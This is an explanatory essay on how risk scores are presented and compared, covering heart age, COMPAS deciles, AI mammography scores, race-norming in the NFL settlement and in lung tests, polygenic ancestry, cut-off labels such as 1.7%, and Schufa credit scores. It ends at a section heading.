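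The choice of comparison also determines how many people get bad news. A tool that compares people with someone whose values are all healthy will give most of them a risk age above their actual age, because most people have at least one value that isn't ideal. HealthDay's *Heart age often older than chronological age* (2025) reports that PREVENT risk ages among American adults are higher than actual ages on average. A person who learns that her heart age is three years above her actual age may not realize this is common.

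A heart age should be easier to remember than "4% over ten years" because it is a single number on a familiar scale. It may also cause more concern. One experiment produced the review's two most credible findings: people thought their risk was larger and felt more strongly about it when they saw a heart age and its distance from their real age than when they saw percentages. Two less credible findings showed no difference, so the review rates the evidence as weak. Evidence about what people intend to do is also weak, and it is mixed. One experiment found that heart age had a stronger effect on intentions than a percentage, but its participants also saw how many years they stood to lose and an extra explanation, either of which might have caused the effect.

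The dispute is about whether this extra concern is a benefit. Khan, who also worked on the PREVENT risk ages, thinks they complement percentiles. Doust told TCTMD that earlier research had found heart-age tools unsuitable for helping patients and doctors decide together about medication. Her view makes sense for a decision about drugs. To weigh a pill that prevents a quarter of heart attacks, the 45-year-old woman needs to know it would reduce her risk from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, and she can't work this out from a risk age of 58.

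AI models now produce similar numbers from images. *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification* compares patients' real ages with a "vascular age" that software predicted from pictures of the back of the eye. The patients were fairly young, and among those with enough data for a PREVENT estimate, the median ten-year risk was 2.37%. A patient in such a group could have a vascular age several years above their real age and still have a 97 or 98 in 100 chance of avoiding cardiovascular disease for a decade.

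### Deciles in court

COMPAS, a program that some American courts and prison services use to assess whether someone will reoffend, gives its results as deciles from 1 to 10. The software calculates a raw score from a questionnaire and the person's criminal record. The developer set the deciles by ranking the raw scores of a norm group, made up of people whom agencies had already assessed, and dividing the ranking into ten equal parts. A defendant in decile 7 therefore scored higher than about 60% of the norm group.

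An agency can choose between several norm groups, such as people in prison and people on probation. Suppose a man's raw score is higher than that of 65% of people on probation but only 35% of people in prison. The same answers and record put him in decile 7 if the agency compares him with people on probation and decile 4 if it compares him with people in prison.

People can easily mistake decile 8 for an 80% chance of rearrest. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published COMPAS scores for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and data on whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. The last column below is rounded to the nearest tenth.

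| Decile | Defendants | Rearrested within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | about 2 in 10 |
| 2 | 941 | about 3 in 10 |
| 3 | 747 | about 4 in 10 |
| 4 | 769 | about 4 in 10 |
| 5 | 681 | about 5 in 10 |
| 6 | 641 | about 6 in 10 |
| 7 | 592 | about 6 in 10 |
| 8 | 512 | about 7 in 10 |
| 9 | 508 | about 7 in 10 |
| 10 | 383 | about 8 in 10 |

The rate rises with the decile, so the ranking is informative. But it rises from about 20% to about 80%, not from 10% to 100%, and nobody could have known that from the deciles alone. The 70% rate in decile 8 is also close to 80% partly by luck. If the police had made half as many arrests, every rate would have been lower and the deciles could have stayed the same.

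The middle column shows that Broward's defendants were not much like the norm group. If they had been, each decile would have held about 10% of them, but decile 1 held 20% and decile 10 only 5%. A defendant in decile 7 ranked above 72% of the other Broward defendants, not 60%.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered such scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw a report that included high COMPAS scores. He argued that this violated his right to a fair sentence, partly because the developer kept its method secret and partly because the scores described groups. The court ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not let them determine a sentence. It also required any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score to include written warnings:

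- The developer treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how the software weighs different factors.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on a Wisconsin population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately place minority offenders in higher-risk categories.
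- The developer designed COMPAS to help prison services with decisions such as treatment and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The warning about the national sample is a useful caution about norm groups. But the court did not require the most helpful number, the share of people in the same decile who were rearrested. A judge could read all five warnings carefully and still believe that decile 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest.

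### Where the two women stand

The women of 42 and 62 both have a 2.0% chance of breast cancer within five years, and either might ask whether that is normal. *Mammography Study Shows Dynamic Changes of AI Risk Scores* (Hall, 2026) gives a partial answer. It describes a study in which researchers ran an AI model called Mirai on 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, whose median age was 61. Among women who remained free of cancer, the median score was between 1.8 and 2.2.

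Hall gives these scores without a unit, but they are almost certainly percentage risks over five years, like the two women's. HealthDay's *AI based risk scores from screening mammograms predict cancer risk* calls them five-year risk scores, and the study's lead author, Constance Lehman, compares scores of this kind with a threshold of 1.7%. US guidelines count a woman's risk as elevated above that threshold, so more than half of these cancer-free women had elevated scores at both the start and end of the study.

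AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer* reports a median score of 1.8 six years before the last mammogram in the study and 2.2 at that mammogram. These medians don't show how scores differ between younger and older women.

The 62-year-old is close to the median age in the study, and her 2.0% is close to the median score, so her result looks ordinary. The 42-year-old's 2.0% is probably well above the median for her age, because breast cancer is more than twice as common among women in their early sixties as among women in their early forties. How far above can't be determined from the study. If their clinic uses a different model, Mirai's medians may not apply to either woman.

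A woman can also compare her score with her own previous one, which needs no norm group. Lehman gives the example of two women with a 1.6% risk this year, one of whom was at 1.1% last year and the other at 1.6%. She expects their risks over the next five years to differ. In the study, scores rose by an average of 1.13 a year among women who developed cancer and 0.09 among those who did not.

However, the researchers already knew who had developed cancer when they compared these trends. The women with cancer had their last mammogram within a year of diagnosis, when the software may have been picking up existing tumours. Before a clinic reports such a rise in a letter, somebody should count how many women with a similar rise went on to develop cancer.

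The clinic can use its own records to compare each woman's estimate with those of other women her age. Suppose the median estimate is 1.0% for women aged 40 to 44 and 2.0% for women aged 60 to 64. After the sentence about 100 women with the same result, the older woman's letter could add, "This is a typical estimate for women aged 60 to 64 at our clinic." The younger woman's could add, "The typical estimate for women aged 40 to 44 at our clinic is about 1 in 100."

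The clinic could instead tell the younger woman that her risk is higher than that of 90% of women her age, if its records showed this. That would probably worry her much more, but it would leave out how small the difference is, about 1 extra case per 100 women over five years. The comparison still has some value, because she has more years ahead of her than the older woman, and being above average at 42 may be a sign of higher risk later. A five-year estimate doesn't cover those later years, so she would need a separate estimate of her longer-term risk.

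## Race, ancestry and sex in the comparison group

Age is a fairly harmless way to choose a comparison group, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. Choosing by race can be harmful, because racial groups differ in schooling, income, pollution and medical care, all of which affect test results. A clinic that ranks a Black patient only against other Black patients hides the effect of those conditions on the whole group. The patient's result can then look normal only because many others in the group are also worse off, and the patient may conclude that the group is naturally different.

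### One score, two norms

Suppose a retired man scores 30 points on a memory test. Healthy people average 45 points in group A and 40 in group B. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10 points. A compensation scheme pays anyone who scores below the 10th percentile of their comparison group.

| Norm group | Healthy average | His distance below it | His percentile | Payment |
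|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 15 points | 7th | Yes |
| Group B | 40 | 10 points | 16th | No |

The man gave the same answers in both rows, but they look better against the lower-scoring norm group. If he used to score 45, he has lost 15 points, but under the group B norm he counts as having started at 40 and lost 10. He would have to score below about 27 to receive a payment under the group B norm, but only below about 32 under the group A norm.

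The argument for the group B norm is that the group A norm would wrongly label about 22 in 100 healthy people in group B as impaired, instead of the intended 10. Some of these people have always scored 31. Whether the separate norm is fair depends on why the averages differ. If the cause is poor schooling, the scheme could adjust for schooling directly. If it is untreated high blood pressure, some of the "healthy" people in the norm group are already losing their memory, and the norm counts that loss as normal.

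### The NFL concussion settlement

Something very similar happened in American football. In 2015 a court approved a settlement that offered the National Football League's nearly 20,000 retired players compensation for dementia and several other brain diseases. Doctors tested the players' memory and thinking, then adjusted the scores for race using a formula based on the assumption that Black people start from a lower level. A Black player therefore had to score lower than a white player to show the same decline. About 60% of living retirees were Black.

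Before the league used the adjustment, known as race-norming, neurologists had long used age, education and race to help diagnose dementia, with race as a rough stand-in for social and economic background. But experts said nobody had meant the formula to decide payouts in a legal case, according to WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022). Its use in the payouts went unnoticed for several years, until lawyers for two former Pittsburgh Steelers, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the league in 2020.

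In December of that year, the psychologist Katherine Possin criticised the practice in a medical journal. She argued that testers should use "brain health" factors instead of lower benchmarks for Black players (Leigh, 2020, *'Race Norming' Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia*). ABC News then uncovered emails and data suggesting that the rules made it harder for Black players to qualify, and the judge overseeing the settlement ordered the two sides into mediation.

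The league promised in June 2021 to drop race-norming, but it kept defending the practice in court filings and denied that race-norming had made payouts harder to get. The Washington Post challenged that denial after reviewing hundreds of pages of confidential records from the families of three former players (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021). The players' lead lawyer, Christopher Seeger, also defended the practice at first, but later told ABC that he had been wrong.

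The NFL and the former players agreed to ban race norms for both Black and white players. The agreement also barred either side from appealing a decision on the grounds that a doctor had not used them, according to ABC News' *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program*. A panel of experts would develop race-neutral norms, and the administrators would rescore the affected tests. The court approved the plan in March 2022, when the Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that it could cost the league another $100 million or more.

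By August 2022 the administrators had rescored the tests of 646 Black men, and nearly half now qualified for an award. Sixty-one had early to moderate dementia, and their awards averaged more than $600,000. Nearly 250 had milder dementia, which entitled them to up to $35,000 of further testing and treatment. These results are hard to reconcile with the league's claim that the norms had made no difference.

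The first 646 Black retirees had the strongest cases, since they had passed the other checks and, according to WHYY, would have qualified if they were white. The results therefore do not show that half of all Black retirees were wrongly refused. Even among these 646, only half qualified after rescoring, possibly because the new norms replaced the white norms as well as the Black ones.

In another analysis of retired players, those with more risk factors for heart disease were more likely to have impaired attention, memory and processing speed when race-neutral norms were used. The link was weaker with the old, race-based norms. Concussion history did not predict impairment. The analysis suggests that a doctor using the old norms would have been less likely to notice a health problem that might be treatable.

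Race-norming also implied that Black people in general have less cognitive ability. Ken Jenkins, a retired player who campaigned against it, asked how anyone could think that a person "comes out of the womb with less cognitive ability". The formula's users may have used race only as a proxy for schooling, but a player who learned that his benchmark was lower because he was Black had no way of knowing that.

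### Lung tests without race

A lung-function test measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. Reference equations predict what a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height would manage. The standard equations from 2012 also used race, and predicted smaller volumes for Black and Asian people than for white people of the same height. Their 2022 replacements use the same data but roughly average the racial groups. The main American and European societies of lung specialists now endorse only the race-neutral set.

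In 2020, a 72-year-old Black woman on the American waiting list for lung transplants could breathe out 1.96 litres. The older equations put this at 75% of a normal value of about 2.6 litres, while the new ones put it at 65% of about 3.0 litres. With the new equations she would have moved up 150 places on a list of 1,399 people and waited an estimated 4.6 weeks less. Hers was the largest gain on the list, and doctors have since stopped using this test to set transplant priority.

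Researchers estimated in 2024 what a complete switch would do to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can take the test.

| What the test helps decide | People whose result could change |
|---|---|
| Whether someone's breathing is impaired | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Fitness to work as a firefighter | 2.28 million |
| Severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.05 million |
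| Veterans' disability payments | 413,000 |

Some of these changes would have no practical effect, since most of the people in the firefighter row will never apply for the job. Findings of one broad type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

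But a lower lung score does not always help the person who receives it. With lower scores, about 754,000 more Black adults would fail the firefighting standard. In another study, surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results, which could spare some patients a dangerous operation but deny others a cure.

The race-neutral equations and the old race-specific ones predicted symptoms, new disease and death almost equally well. Their accuracy never differed by more than about 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the usual cut-off, the race-neutral equations flagged more of the Black participants who had or developed breathing problems, and also more of those who did not. Nobody yet knows how many of the additional people flagged have real disease. There is some reason to doubt the old norms, because the "healthy"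 people behind them may have included some with undetected lung damage. If such damage was more common among Black participants, it would have become part of what counts as normal for them in the old equations.

According to Mass General Brigham, physicians and researchers have also persuaded the American Medical Association to advise against using race when doctors rate lung impairment. The same team warned against relying too heavily on "objective" cut-offs. A patient whose rating changes needs an explanation along with the new number. The letter to the woman above could have read: "You can breathe out 65% of the amount we expect for a healthy woman of your age and height. Your lungs have not changed, but an older method, which also used race, would have given 75%."

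### Polygenic scores and ancestry

Ancestry causes a different problem for scores based on DNA, because average raw scores can differ between populations even if the disease is equally common in both. Suppose a polygenic score covers 100 variants and adds one point for each copy a person carries, and everyone carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. If each variant is present in 30% of the copies of its DNA site among people of European descent, their average score is 100 × 2 × 0.30 = 60. If the share is 35% in a second population, the average is 70.

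A woman from the second population who scores 70 points is average among people of similar ancestry. Among people of European descent, she would be at about the 94th percentile if people inherit the variants independently. A report that used the European ranking would place her in the top tenth for genetic risk when she might have no extra risk.

The weights also transfer badly between populations. Most of the people in the studies behind these scores were of European descent, and such studies mainly detect variants that are common among the people they enrol. Many of these variants are only markers, which people usually inherit together with a nearby variant that causes disease. In a population with a different history, people may inherit the marker without the harmful variant, or carry a harmful variant that was rare in the original studies, so the score predicts their risk less accurately.

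Laboratories can correct the ranking by comparing each person with people of similar genetic ancestry, but this does not restore the lost accuracy. Two people can both be reported at the 95th percentile even though the score predicts a much larger increase in risk for one than for the other. Suppose that each standard deviation of a score multiplies the odds of disease by 1.6 in people of European descent and by 1.2 in another population. Someone at the 95th percentile, about 1.64 standard deviations above average, would have about 2.2 times the average odds in the first population (1.6 to the power 1.64) and about 1.35 times in the second.

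Some laboratories withhold the score from people whose ancestry they have not studied enough. Others adjust the ranking, or print a caution that the score may be less accurate for people who are not of European descent. The caution is true but not very useful, because it leaves out whether the person's risk is likely to be higher or lower than stated, and by how much. A bell curve labelled "the population" is worse, because the recipient cannot tell whose scores it shows.

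A better report would name the comparison group and give an absolute risk that somebody has checked in people of similar ancestry. If nobody has checked it, the person should get no score, as with any untested population. This is unfair to people whom researchers have neglected, but a misleading number would not make up for that.

### When a message compares racial groups

Even an accurate comparison between racial groups can have unwanted effects on readers. Nicholson, Kreuter and colleagues (2008), in *Unintended effects of emphasizing disparities in cancer communication to African-Americans*, randomly gave 300 African American adults one of four mock news articles. Each presented the same colon cancer information with a different emphasis:

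- colon cancer is an important problem for African Americans
- Black people are doing worse than white people
- Black people are improving, but less than white people
- Black people are improving over time

People who read either article comparing them with white people had more negative feelings, and were less likely to want screening, than the other readers. The article about progress produced the most positive feelings and more interest in screening. Negative feelings seemed to explain much of the difference in interest. The experiment measured what people wanted just after reading and did not track who was later screened.

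The effect also depended on medical mistrust. Peinado, Treiman and colleagues (2020) reported in *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities* that the choice of article made no difference to the wish for screening among readers with little mistrust. The comparison put off readers with more mistrust, whom doctors already found hardest to reach.

Later experiments have not consistently found the same effect on screening. In another colon cancer experiment that Peinado and colleagues reviewed, Black participants who read an article comparing races felt more insulted, discouraged and angry than those who read a different article, but were no less willing to have the test. Comparing diabetes rates between races did not change whether Black participants would join a prevention study. For gonorrhoea, the message that most increased interest in testing gave the high rate among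 Black people without comparing it with the rate in any other group.

Jiawei Liu and Jeff Niederdeppe of Cornell University reviewed 17 experiments, 16 of which compared racial groups. In most of them, the comparison made no significant difference to what people did or planned to do, and in some it reduced their interest in healthier choices, according to *How journalists frame racial disparities in health can matter* (Madhusoodanan, 2024). *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions* (Fox, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 1,353 New Yorkers. Half read an article about racial inequality in Covid-19 and the need to reach minority groups with vaccines, and half read one about giving health workers priority. The study found no difference between the two groups in willingness to be vaccinated, whether readers were Black, Hispanic or white.

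The comparison more often affects the group at lower risk, whose members feel safer than they should. In two Cornell experiments, on breast cancer deaths and colon cancer screening, white readers underestimated their own risk and Black readers felt more disadvantaged, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why this matters* (2024). Black readers of an article comparing skin cancer rates also lowered their estimate of their group's risk, so the false reassurance isn't limited to white readers.

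Comparisons can also do good. *Effects of Race-Specific Prevalence and Racial Disparity Information About Obesity and Diabetes* (2024) describes two experiments with a total of 1,232 American adults. Comparing Black and white obesity rates increased support for policies to reduce the gap, but made Black respondents less likely to cut calories. Giving diabetes rates corrected people's overestimates of how common the disease was.

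Whether to include a comparison therefore depends partly on who is reading. A health department that wants voters to pay for more clinics has a reason to publish the gap between groups. A doctor writing to one patient usually doesn't, because the patient can't close the gap and may feel insulted by it. All these experiments used articles or public messages, though, and a letter containing someone's own score could provoke a stronger or weaker reaction.

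Choosing a message by the reader's race can backfire even when the message includes no comparison group. The University of Michigan's *Bad prescription* (2023) reports that among Black Americans who worried about being judged by their race, health information aimed at them as Black people reduced attention, trust and willingness to act.

### Keeping sex and dropping race

The PREVENT equations for heart disease separate the choice of traits used in the estimate from the choice of traits used in the ranking, which are easy to confuse. The earlier equations had separate formulas for Black and white patients and none for anyone else. PREVENT has separate equations for women and men but does not use race. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* explains that clinical and social measurements capture the risk well enough without race, and that predictions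 closely match outcomes in all racial and ethnic groups.

That check is essential because dropping a trait can make a model wrong for some groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have identical blood pressure, cholesterol and other measurements, but over ten years 50 people in the first group develop heart disease and 90 in the second do. A model that ignores the group gives everyone a risk of 7%, which is correct on average but too high for the first group, whose rate is 5%, and too low for the second, whose rate is 9%. American guidelines recommend blood pressure drugs for people with mildly raised pressure once their ten-year risk reaches 7.5%, so the model would place everyone in the second group below the threshold.

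A model that included the group would estimate the second 1,000 people's risk at 9%, and a doctor would offer them treatment. Using the trait helps the higher-risk group here because a model of outcomes adds the group's disadvantage to the estimate. Race-norming hurt the group at higher risk because a norm subtracts that disadvantage before anyone sees the result. The older ranking of heart disease risk within age, sex and race also subtracted it.

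Including race in a model of outcomes also creates problems. If the second group's extra disease comes from bad housing and distant clinics, the model assigns the extra risk even to members of the group who have good housing. The letter may also lead patients to think that their race causes the disease. In lending, a higher estimate can make the disadvantage worse, because charging a group more for its past defaults makes future defaults more likely.

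PREVENT partly gets round this with an optional social deprivation index based on the patient's zip code. Since many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, the index probably carries some of the information that race used to, but it describes the patient's surroundings, which are closer to the likely cause. It is still a group average, so a rich patient in a poor area would get the area's figure.

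The American Heart Association gives no comparable reason for keeping sex. One possible reason is that heart disease tends to develop later in women, so a single equation could easily overestimate their risk and underestimate men's. But differences between the sexes, like racial differences, reflect work, habits and medical care as well as biology. The decision to include either trait should depend on whether a model's predictions still match outcomes in each group without it, as PREVENT's reportedly do without race.

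Keeping sex in the calculator causes problems for some patients. It requires the user to enter a sex, so a transgender patient who takes hormones must choose between two equations, and possibly neither fits.

The association suggests giving patients the figure for "people like you" and explaining that they can change their risk. A Black woman could reasonably take "people like you" to mean Black women, but the equations don't use race, so "100 women of your age with similar blood pressure and cholesterol" would be clearer.

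### Before naming a group

Someone writing to a scored person can ask these questions before mentioning race, ancestry or sex:

1. Did the model use this trait, or has somebody counted outcomes within the group? If neither, leave the group out of the sentence. The clinic should still check its scores in each group it serves. If the 62-year-old woman with the 2.0% estimate is Black, her letter need not mention it, but the clinic should know whether about 2 in 100 Black women with her result develop cancer.
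2. Is the group's average a healthy one? If it isn't, a rank within the group will hide harm, and the absolute risk should come first.
3. What is the group standing in for? If the answer is schooling, income or air pollution, use a measurement of that if there is one.
4. How does the writer know that the reader belongs to the group? A receptionist may have guessed, and a person with parents of different ancestry may fit no category.
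5. Will the choice of group affect money, work or treatment? If so, tell the person, and give the result under the alternative as well.
6. Can the reader do anything with a comparison between groups? If not, give the risk for people with the reader's own result. If the comparison has to stay, explain what causes the difference, so that the reader does not put it down to biology.

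## Labels, cut-offs and stigma

Many reports put a word such as "high" or "average" beside the number, and some give only the word. The software picks the word by comparing the score with a cut-off. Suppose three women have five-year breast cancer risks of 1.69%, 1.71% and 3.0%, and the software uses "average" below 1.7% and "intermediate" from 1.7% to 3.0%. The second woman's risk is higher than the first's by only 2 in 10,000, but she gets the same label as the third, whose risk is higher than hers by 129 in 10,000.

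Cut-offs exist because many decisions are yes or no, such as whether a clinic offers a woman an MRI scan, which can find cancers that a mammogram misses. Cut-offs can work well for such decisions. AJMC's *5-Year Absolute Risk–Based Breast Cancer Screening Could Save More Lives* (2026) describes two simulation models that compared 47 plans for screening women according to their five-year risk with the usual age-based advice. Nine of the plans reduced deaths at least as much as the usual advice and caused fewer false alarms. But a cut-off that works for deciding who gets a scan may still describe one woman's risk poorly.

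### Absolute risk or rank

A cut-off can be a fixed probability, such as 3% over five years, or a fixed rank, such as the top 5% of scores. eMERGE, an American research project that gives people reports on their genetic and family risk of several diseases, uses rank for its polygenic scores. According to eMERGE's *Risk Reports Explainer*, "high risk" on such a score means the top 2 to 10% of the population, with a different threshold for each condition.

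Like a percentile, this label shows someone that her score is unusual, but not how likely she is to become ill.

eMERGE sensibly warns that "not high risk" does not mean low risk. Its definition of the threshold is confusing, though. It describes the threshold as the point at which someone's risk is higher than the average person's, but far more than 10% of people have an above-average polygenic score. Someone at the 80th percentile is above average and would still get "not at high risk".

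Ranking people by risk score is a good way to share out something scarce. DenseBreast-info, an American website about breast density and screening, describes a Swedish trial in which researchers averaged the scores of three AI models and invited some of the women in the top 6.9% for an MRI. Of the 663 women invited, 559 had the scan, and it found cancer at a rate of 64 per 1,000 scans. An earlier trial found 16.5 per 1,000 among women with extremely dense breasts. If a hospital can scan only 7 women in 100, it should choose the 7 with the highest scores, but it shouldn't use the number of scanners it has to decide whether a woman's letter describes her as high risk.

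A clinic can also rank women within their own age group. Leggat-Barr, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Breast cancer risk level and prediction of tumor aggressiveness*, studied 11,915 women in San Francisco and counted a woman as high risk if her five-year estimate was in the top quarter for her age. The cut-off was 0.44% at age 35 and 2.43% at 74, so a 35-year-old with a 0.5% risk was "high risk", while a 74-year-old with a 2.0% risk was "low risk".

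Over a median of 6.9 years, 128 of the 4,005 women in the high-risk group developed invasive breast cancer (3.2%), as did 126 of the 7,910 in the low-risk group (1.6%). The high-risk group had twice the risk, but about half of the cancers were in women whom a low-risk label would have reassured. The high-risk women were not clearly more likely to develop advanced cancer, although only 40 women did, too few to rule out a difference. A woman who reads "high risk" may well be thinking of advanced cancer.

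### Two women, one label

The AI breast score uses absolute cut-offs. In the analysis that RSNA published, a five-year risk below 1.7% was average, 1.7 to 3.0% was intermediate, and above 3.0% was high. These thresholds come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres that writes treatment and screening guidelines. Targeted Oncology (2026) reports that the NCCN's 2026 guidelines define an AI estimate of 1.7% or more as "increased risk" from the age of 35, which is a reason for doctors to consider extra imaging and discuss preventive drugs.

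The women of 42 and 62 both have an estimate of 2.0%, so each could receive a letter calling her risk "intermediate" or "increased", depending on which wording the clinic copied. For the older woman, "increased" is misleading because her risk is typical for her age. DenseBreast-info notes that nearly all women over 58 could meet the 1.7% criterion, but its *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening* says only that most do. "Most" fits better with the AI scores in the previous section on percentiles, where the median was about 2 among cancer-free women with a median age of 61.

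For the younger woman, the label may be too mild. Doctors have traditionally used lifetime risk to decide who should have an MRI every year, with 20 to 25% counting as high and about 12.5% as average. Lifetime risk falls as a woman ages, because she has fewer years left in which to develop cancer, while five-year risk rises. About 20% of women in their forties are at high risk by the lifetime definition, compared with 5% of women in their sixties. In 2026 Graham Colditz and colleagues estimated which five-year risk corresponds to a 20% lifetime risk at each age:

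| Age | Matching five-year risk |
|---|---|
| 40 to 44 | 1.34% |
| 45 to 49 | 2.05% |
| 50 to 54 | 2.64% |
| 55 to 59 | 3.3% |
| 60 to 64 | 4.65% |
| 65 to 69 | 6.93% |
| 70 to 74 | 10.85% |

The 42-year-old's 2.0% is about one and a half times the figure for her age, while the 62-year-old's is less than half the figure for hers. By the lifetime definition, the younger woman could qualify for yearly MRI and the older woman would fall well short, but the AI bands put them in the same category. A 42-year-old with an estimate of 1.5% would be even worse off, because her letter would describe her risk as average.

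The table is a guide to the cut-offs, and a clinic shouldn't use it to convert one woman's AI score into a lifetime risk. Colditz and colleagues worked with the Gail model, which uses a woman's age, family history and similar facts. An AI model uses only the image, and may give a high score because of something that mainly affects her risk over the next few years.

The wording of the label can also affect who pays for a scan. The NCCN recommends MRI for women at 20% lifetime risk, but only asks doctors to "consider" it for those at or above 1.7% five-year risk. DenseBreast-info warns that American insurers usually cover a scan if it is recommended in the report, but may refuse if the report only lists it as something to consider. It prefers a five-year cut-off of about 3% for women under 60 and a higher one for older women, because scanning every woman over 1.7% would leave fewer appointments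 for those who need them most.

A different model might also have given either woman a different label. Imaging Technology News reports a comparison of three risk models, using a cut-off of 1.67%, in which more than 21% of women were high risk by one model and average by another. In total, 46.6% were high risk by at least one model. This disagreement is a better reason for caution than the investigators' argument that many of these women would be wrongly classified, since most would not develop cancer within five years. That argument is poor because a 2% risk already implies that about 98 in 100 women will stay free of cancer.

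Bands can hide large changes too. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* describes a woman whose score was 2.0 in 2015, 2.1 in 2018, 3.4 in 2019 and 3.6 in 2021. In 2022, when she was 75, her score was 15.3 and doctors found cancer. With the three bands, her label would have changed from intermediate to high when her score rose by 1.3 points, but stayed the same when it rose by 11.7. This is one case, which the researchers presumably chose because it was striking, but the label would hide a rise within the top band for any woman.

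### Where 1.7% came from

The 1.7% cut-off that now marks a woman's risk as "increased" began as an entry rule for a drug trial. In 1992 American researchers started testing whether tamoxifen could prevent breast cancer in healthy women. Women aged 60 and over could join on age alone. Those between 35 and 59 needed a risk at least equal to that of an average 60-year-old, about 17 in 1,000 over five years, according to *Breast Cancer Prevention Trial Results Published* (1998). The exact figure in the trial's main paper, *Tamoxifen for prevention of breast cancer* (1998), was 1.66%.

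Tamoxifen roughly halved the number of invasive breast cancers, from 175 among women who took a placebo to 89 among those who took the drug. It also increased cancers of the womb lining from 15 to 36 and blood clots in the lung from 6 to 18.

The FDA approved tamoxifen as a preventive drug for women aged 35 and over with a five-year risk of at least 1.67%. *Estimates of the number of US women who could benefit from tamoxifen* (2003) estimated that 10.2 million women qualified, or 15.5% of those aged 35 to 79 without breast cancer. Among white women, 18.7% were eligible, but only 4.9% could expect more benefit than harm. Among Black women, the figures were 5.7% and 0.6%.

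Age explains part of this gap. Gail (2010) points out that a woman under 50 whose risk is at the 1.67% cut-off stands to benefit from tamoxifen. A woman in her sixties needs a higher risk of breast cancer before the drug is worth taking, because it is more likely to cause her a stroke, a blood clot or womb cancer. So a single cut-off did not suit women of all ages, even for the decision it was first used for.

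The same rule gives a different cut-off in another country. When researchers in Jordan put local rates of breast cancer into the Gail model, the average five-year risk of the women over 60 in their study was 0.65%, and they made that the cut-off for high risk (*The Application of Gail Model to Predict the Risk*). A Jordanian woman with a 0.7% risk would count as high risk there, while an American woman with a 1.6% risk would count as average.

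The 1.7% cut-off still has some use, because a cut-off has to be somewhere and doctors have decades of experience with this one. But the trial compared a pill with a placebo, and an MRI scan has different benefits and harms. A woman who reads "increased risk" will probably assume, wrongly, that somebody found 1.7% to be the point at which breast cancer becomes unusually likely.

### "High risk" in court and "90%" at the bank

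Labels can be most misleading when the event they predict is rare. COMPAS gives defendants a separate score for violence alongside its general score. In 2016, ProPublica examined the Florida data and found that only about 20% of people with a medium or high violence score were arrested for a violent offence in the next two years, compared with about 8% of those with a low score.

The score did separate the groups, but about four in five people it rated medium or high risk were not arrested for a violent crime within two years. The share arrested would be even lower in the months before a trial, the period for which a judge decides on detention, because there is much less time for an arrest. The two-year share is somewhat higher for the high group alone, and arrests miss violent crimes that nobody reports. Still, a judge who takes "high risk of violence" to mean "will probably be violent"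 is making a serious mistake, and can't tell that from the label.

A number can be as misleading as a label if readers don't know where its cut-offs are. Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, which holds data on about 68 million people, used to express a person's creditworthiness as the percentage likelihood that they would pay as agreed. According to *SCHUFA Score*, from the flat-sharing site WG-Gesucht, a score above 97% was very good and 95 to 97% was good. Anything between 80 and 90% already meant a clearly raised or high risk.

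Someone who scored 90% could easily take it for an excellent result, as it would be in an exam. But it implies that about 10 in 100 people with that score fail to pay, more than three times the 3 in 100 among people who score 97%. The percentage gave the chance of paying, when it was meant to show the risk of not paying. "About 10 in 100 people with your score do not pay as agreed" would have been much harder to misread.

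In 2026 Schufa replaced its percentage scores with points from 100 to 999, which it says it did for clarity. The points come from twelve criteria, and anyone can add them up. According to Expatica, 776 points or more is outstanding, 709 to 775 is good and 642 to 708 is acceptable. Being able to check the total is an improvement, and people are unlikely to mistake 695 points for a probability. But 695 points doesn't show how many people with that total fail to pay, whereas the percentage did for those who knew how to read it.

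*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints about the change that reached advice centres between March and May. People with very good ratings had dropped to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although nothing in their finances or payments had changed. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts received 695 points. Another man's rating rose under the old system and fell a day later under the new one.

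These are selected complaints, so they can't show how common the problem is, and a lower rating may be accurate. Schufa doesn't directly store income or assets, so its model couldn't take the 300,000 euros into account. The label changed because the method changed, but people naturally read it as a judgement on their own behaviour. Some told the advice centres they now felt they had to consider their score before switching to a cheaper provider.

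Schufa also promises that individuals and companies will see the same score, but this holds only for companies that have switched to the new score. Schufa says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of companies had switched, and it expects about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. A customer may therefore look up a "good" score while a phone company turns her down based on an older one.

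Medical labels can change in the same way. *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk* describes interviews with 22 women at a British clinic that had recalculated their ten-year risk using DNA and breast density. One woman's estimate fell from 6.45% to 2.7%, and the clinic reduced her screening from yearly to every three years. Another's fell from 12.5% to 7%, but her care stayed the same. Like the lung-test letter, their letters need to explain that only the method has changed.

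### What a label does to the person who receives it

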